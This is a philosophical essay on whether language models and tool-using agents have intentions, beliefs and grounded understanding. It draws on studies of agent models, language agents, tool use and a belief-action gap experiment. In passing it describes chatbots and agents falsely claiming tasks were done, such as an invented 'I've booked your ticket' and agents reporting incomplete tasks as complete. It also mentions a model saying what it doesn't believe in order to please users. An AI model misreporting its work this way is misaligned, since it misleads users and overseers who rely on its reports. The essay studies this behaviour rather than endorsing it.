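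A model's grasp can therefore be close to complete for permanents, partial for colour and poorer still for touch. It can even vary within one concept. Heat has a mathematical side, and a simple rule says that a drink cools at a rate proportional to how much hotter it is than the room. If the tea starts at 90 degrees in a room at 20 degrees, its temperature T after t minutes is:

T = 20 + 70e^(−kt)

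Here k depends on the cup, and e is a constant equal to about 2.718. If k is 0.03, the tea reaches 60 degrees after about 19 minutes. A text-only model can derive the rule, explain it and use it as well as a physicist. But it can't determine that the tea started at 90 degrees, or that this cup loses heat faster than most, unless somebody measures these things and types them in.

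## Acting on prompts, from text replies to agents that use tools, 2022 to 2026

Whether a text-only model acts on an instruction only in a shallow sense depends on the instruction. It can follow an instruction to work out when a cup of tea will be cool enough to drink, but not one to pick up the cup.

### Saying it, writing it, doing it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a train ticket to Leeds, and it replies "I've booked your ticket" although no ticket exists. The chatbot has only claimed to do what she asked. If she asks for a four-line poem about tea and it writes one, it has done what she asked by producing text. If it buys a ticket in her name or repairs a program on her computer, it changes something outside the conversation.

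*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an intention is a commitment to a course of action. Someone who intends to do something considers only the options that fit that commitment, whereas someone who merely desires it can go on weighing every option. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an agent with an intention has to work out how to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions, and tracks whether its attempts succeed. For example, a woman who intends to catch the nine o'clock train works out how to reach the station, turns down a nine o'clock meeting and checks the departure board. She need not intend the side effects, such as taking the last seat.

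| | Example | What has to exist for the user to get what she asked for | What an intention adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing compliance | "I've booked your ticket" | A ticket, which the text doesn't supply | An aim to inform the user, or to mislead her |
| Text that complies | A poem about tea | The poem | Choosing and rejecting lines because of what she wanted |
| A change outside the conversation | A ticket, or a working program | The ticket or the program | Trying again when a payment fails, and stopping after one ticket |

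Writing the poem is hard to describe as acting only in a shallow sense. A model that removes a rhyme because the user asked for none has adjusted its work to the request, and a person dictating a poem can do the same without any physical action. Saying that the model wrote it "linguistically" adds only that poems are made of words. In the case of the false claim about the ticket, the model hasn't acted on the request even shallowly.

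A better candidate for shallow action is a system that submits a booking, receives an error message and tells the user that the booking succeeded. It has taken a sensible step towards getting a ticket but has not tracked the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed they were not.

Actions also provide evidence about a system's beliefs that its words alone do not. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that in conversation alone, a language model has no strong distinction between acting and speaking. If it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement gives its belief. If a system says the train leaves at nine and then buys a ticket for the ten o'clock, the purchase is further evidence of what it believes.

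### Models of authors

Before such systems were common, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas claimed in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that models trained to predict text sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever probably wrote a text, and that these inferences affect what the models write next.

He illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article had one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles. He could then tell which kind of author had written a new article, with 98 per cent accuracy, from the network's activity halfway through it. When he started the network in the average state for the first group, 89 per cent of what it wrote fitted that group.

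The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, since one article could contradict another. Andreas therefore denied that it was an agent, though it could imitate one. He found a similar pattern in work by Stephanie Lin and colleagues on questions that people online usually answer wrongly. A prompt about a Professor Smith who wanted to answer truthfully raised a model's share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 per cent. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered that share to under 20 per cent.

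These results show that a model can represent a goal without having it, as a novelist can represent a murderer's goal without sharing it. The comparison weakens when the represented goal controls everything the system does. A novelist has other aims, such as finishing the book, that explain why the murderer speaks as he does. If developers train a model to write as a single helpful assistant and then let it buy tickets, there may be no author with different aims behind the assistant.

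Andreas thought the models of 2022 lacked several things a robust agent needs, including a way to form long-term memories, solve planning problems and reason about perception and control. Developers have since supplied some of these with software outside the model.

### Are the dispositions stable?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether models have stable dispositions to act. They first consider the objection that a system that only produces text can take too few actions. They reply that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires, and that much of what people do today is done through text.

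Part of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more after it had played the receiver. A later version asked for less as the receiver after it had made offers. These shifts could reflect an understanding of the other player's position, or they could arise because earlier turns were still in the prompt and influenced the next answer.

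Coding agents are better evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that divide a large task into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and revise a plan that fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes certain things about the program and wants to satisfy the user. The single desire Frankish attributes to language models, to play a conversational game, does not obviously explain why an agent would reopen a file.

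Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training may give the model a mix of tendencies that vary with the prompt rather than one coherent set of desires. Whether memories carry over depends on the system. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes software that stores facts and records of past sessions for a model.

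The patchwork is harder to dismiss. A slight change of wording can change how a model behaves, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. One response, close to Chalmers's view that users talk to separate threads, is that every session creates a new agent. Another is that the model always wants to please the user and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. Almost any set of answers would fit that goal, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have robust dispositions to act.

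A robot with cameras and hands could have equally unstable intentions, however, so instability does not make an intention linguistic. If models lack intentions because their goals shift with the prompt, "unstable" describes the defect better than "linguistic" does.

### Beliefs in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, reach a more confident conclusion about language agents, which combine a model with files that record observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town. Each inhabitant keeps a diary in English, and a program gives the important entries to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. One inhabitant started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the others, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan.

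Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs and desires on shallow theories, because it tends to do what would make the party happen and its many conversations would be hard to explain otherwise. They think it also has them on deep theories, because its diary entries are true or false and affect what it does, and everyday reasoning about beliefs and desires predicts its behavior.

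Some theories of belief and desire give a different answer. For Schwitzgebel, an agent without consciousness is at best a borderline believer. If wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen, an unconscious agent has no desires. And if belief and desire are defined by the roles psychology finds for them in human brains and behaviour, a language agent may be built too differently to have either.

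The emptiness objection applies to the diary. English speakers gave its sentences their meaning, and a railway computer also acts on a stored sentence such as "no seats left" without believing it. A deep theorist can partly answer that everyday psychology predicts a great deal about the agent but little else about the railway computer. That answer concerns the role of the sentences, and does not show that their meaning comes from the agent rather than from English speakers.

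Smallville also shows that an agent limited to text can still have access to the things it acts on. The program gives the agent a text description of where it is and whom it has met. A party there consists only of the program's records, so an agent that changes those records has brought about a party rather than merely described one.

### Repairing a tea program

Many systems in use in 2026 deal with things outside any such simulation. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code around it. The model writes a command, the harness carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. This repeats without a person guiding each step, and the model can change its approach when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that some models also take images, converting pictures and words into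 vectors in one shared space so that a photograph of a cat can be connected directly to the word "cat". They also mention PaLM-E, in which a model directs a robot arm that can pick out a bag of potato chips from other objects.

Consider an invented task. A program reads a thermometer in a cup and warns the drinker if the tea is above 60 degrees Celsius. The thermometer reports Fahrenheit, but the program treats its readings as Celsius. It therefore warns that tea at 100 degrees Fahrenheit, which is lukewarm, will scald. A user asks an agent to fix it. The correct conversion is:

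Celsius = (Fahrenheit − 32) × 5/9

In the table, an entry or an exit is a step into or out of language of the kind Sellars described.

| What the agent does | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| Reads the user's request | Receives another speaker's words |
| Opens the program file | Exit, then entry |
| Concludes that the readings are in Fahrenheit | Move from one sentence to another |
| Adds the conversion but leaves out the brackets | Exit, which changes the file |
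| Runs the program on a reading of 100 and gets 82.2 and a warning | Exit, then entry |
| Works out that the program multiplied before it subtracted | Move from one sentence to another |
| Adds the brackets, runs the program again and gets 37.8 and no warning | Exit, then entry |
| Tells the user that the program works | Speaks to another speaker |

The figure 82.2 reaches the model as text, but nobody wrote it. It depends on what the program does, and a different edit would have produced a different figure. This is why it counts as an entry, whereas "my tea is too hot" passes on something the user has already put into words. The agent's mistake also makes most sense as a mistake about the program, which the agent wrongly took to convert temperatures correctly. A defender of intentional states needs to find errors of this kind.

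The agent interacts almost entirely with the program, though, so tools connect some of its concepts to things outside language before others. It can now relate "file", "test" and "run" to files, tests and programs that it can inspect and change. For "hot", it has gained at most a thermometer reading. Controlling a kettle would deepen its understanding of the word but give it no idea of how a scald feels.

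It also matters whether we are describing the model or the whole agent. The harness opens the file and stores the notes, while the model may still receive and produce only text. One can say that the model is purely linguistic without saying the same of the agent. Similarly, a person who directs a boiler repair by telephone deals only in words, but that person and the one at the boiler repair it together.

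### Do tools supply what was missing?

One view is that a system that can open files, take photographs and check its work does more than process language, so there is no reason to call its understanding merely linguistic. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives this view some support. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete", which weakens the premise of Bender and Koller's octopus story. The book adds that this feedback arrives mostly as text.

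On the other reading, which Luciano Floridi and colleagues defend in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), the number of tools a system has makes no difference. They argue that people connect words to the world by perceiving things, acting on them and answering to one another for what they say, while models work with text that people have already connected in these ways. Images and the results of searches or programs only add content to process. Taking many steps does not help, because "iterating ungrounded steps does not yield grounding". They say the same of robots, which process digital representations of sensor data.

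The test result, 82.2, is a problem for this argument. Floridi and colleagues define their store of content as material that people wrote, but no one wrote that result. They could widen the definition to cover anything that reaches the model as a representation. But they would then need to explain why a camera's signal counts as a representation and an eye's signal counts as contact, since eyes also turn light into nerve signals. They appeal to the richness of human experience. That may be a real difference, but a robot without experience would lack it too, however much it saw and touched, so it doesn't support calling a model's grasp specifically linguistic.

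In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the connection between a model's words and the world depends on whether the system learned from getting the world right or wrong. In their view, a camera or body neither guarantees that connection nor is required for it. They give the example of SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to divide "bring me an apple" into steps such as finding the apple and picking it up. The model's training did not depend on whether the robot succeeded, so they think the robot's movements do nothing to connect the model's words to apples. They contrast SayCan with an agent in a virtual world that learned the names of unfamiliar objects and was rewarded for following instructions such as "pick up a dax".

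Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a statement should fit the world, whereas a goal such as "pick up the apple" requires someone to change the world to fit it. If the apple stays on the table, the goal is unfulfilled rather than false. This matters for intentions because a model could be good at producing goals for a robot and still have no state that registers whether there is an apple.

By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, a list of what a system can see and do is not enough to show how deep its grasp is, because two systems with the same tools can differ in how they were trained. If developers rewarded a model during training for code that passes tests, some of its states may have the function of tracking what programs do. If developers attached tools to a finished text model, its earlier training gave it no such function, though Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model can sometimes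 acquire one from examples in its prompt.

The evidence on images also counts against a simple version of the first reading, because pictures give a model a new connection that it can still use badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models with vision have struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and cites a 2026 study in which many of the known problems persist.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

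According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, nobody seems to have tested whether acting through tools changes how a model represents what its words are about. One test could start with two copies of a text-only model. The first would run commands and learn from the results, while the second would train on the complete records of those sessions without choosing any commands itself. If acting provides something that reading does not, the first copy should handle unfamiliar cases better, such as deleting a file that another program is using. If both copies did equally well, the first would have learned nothing from using the tools that it couldn't have learned by reading.

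Researchers could also test agents on cases where the text conflicts with the tool results. Suppose a comment in the tea program says that the thermometer reports Celsius, but the thermometer shows 212 in boiling water. An agent that relies on tool results should discount the comment, while one that mainly continues text plausibly would tend to follow it. Researchers would have to vary the wording and the task, because an agent could get one case right by drawing on a familiar example.

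A third approach compares what a model represents with what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and its preferences from its choices. They then calculated:

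belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

Both values depend on the estimated beliefs and preferences. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident that the key is to its right, that reaching the key is worth 1 and missing it 0, and that going up is worth 0.5 wherever the key is. Going right has an expected value of 0.8, so if the model goes up, the gap is 0.3.

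Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In three cases that the researchers give as illustrations, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. This resembles a merely linguistic belief, which shows up in what the model says but not in what it does. The model's internal activity indicated its position less exactly after reasoning, so a clearer sense of position doesn't explain why reasoning helped. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted written reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move tended to follow the transplanted text. Direct edits to its internal activity had much less effect.

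This fits the view that what the model represents affects its actions mainly through words, but the edits may have missed the right internal states. The estimated preferences predicted only 45 per cent of the model's moves in new positions after reasoning, so part of the gap may come from the estimates. The experiment also used only one small model and one map, and the maze was made of text. A stronger test would measure the gap before and after a model learns from its own successes and failures, using places and tools not in its training. If the model stopped walking into walls it could already describe, even in places where it had never practised, its knowledge of walls would have begun to guide its actions as well as its words.
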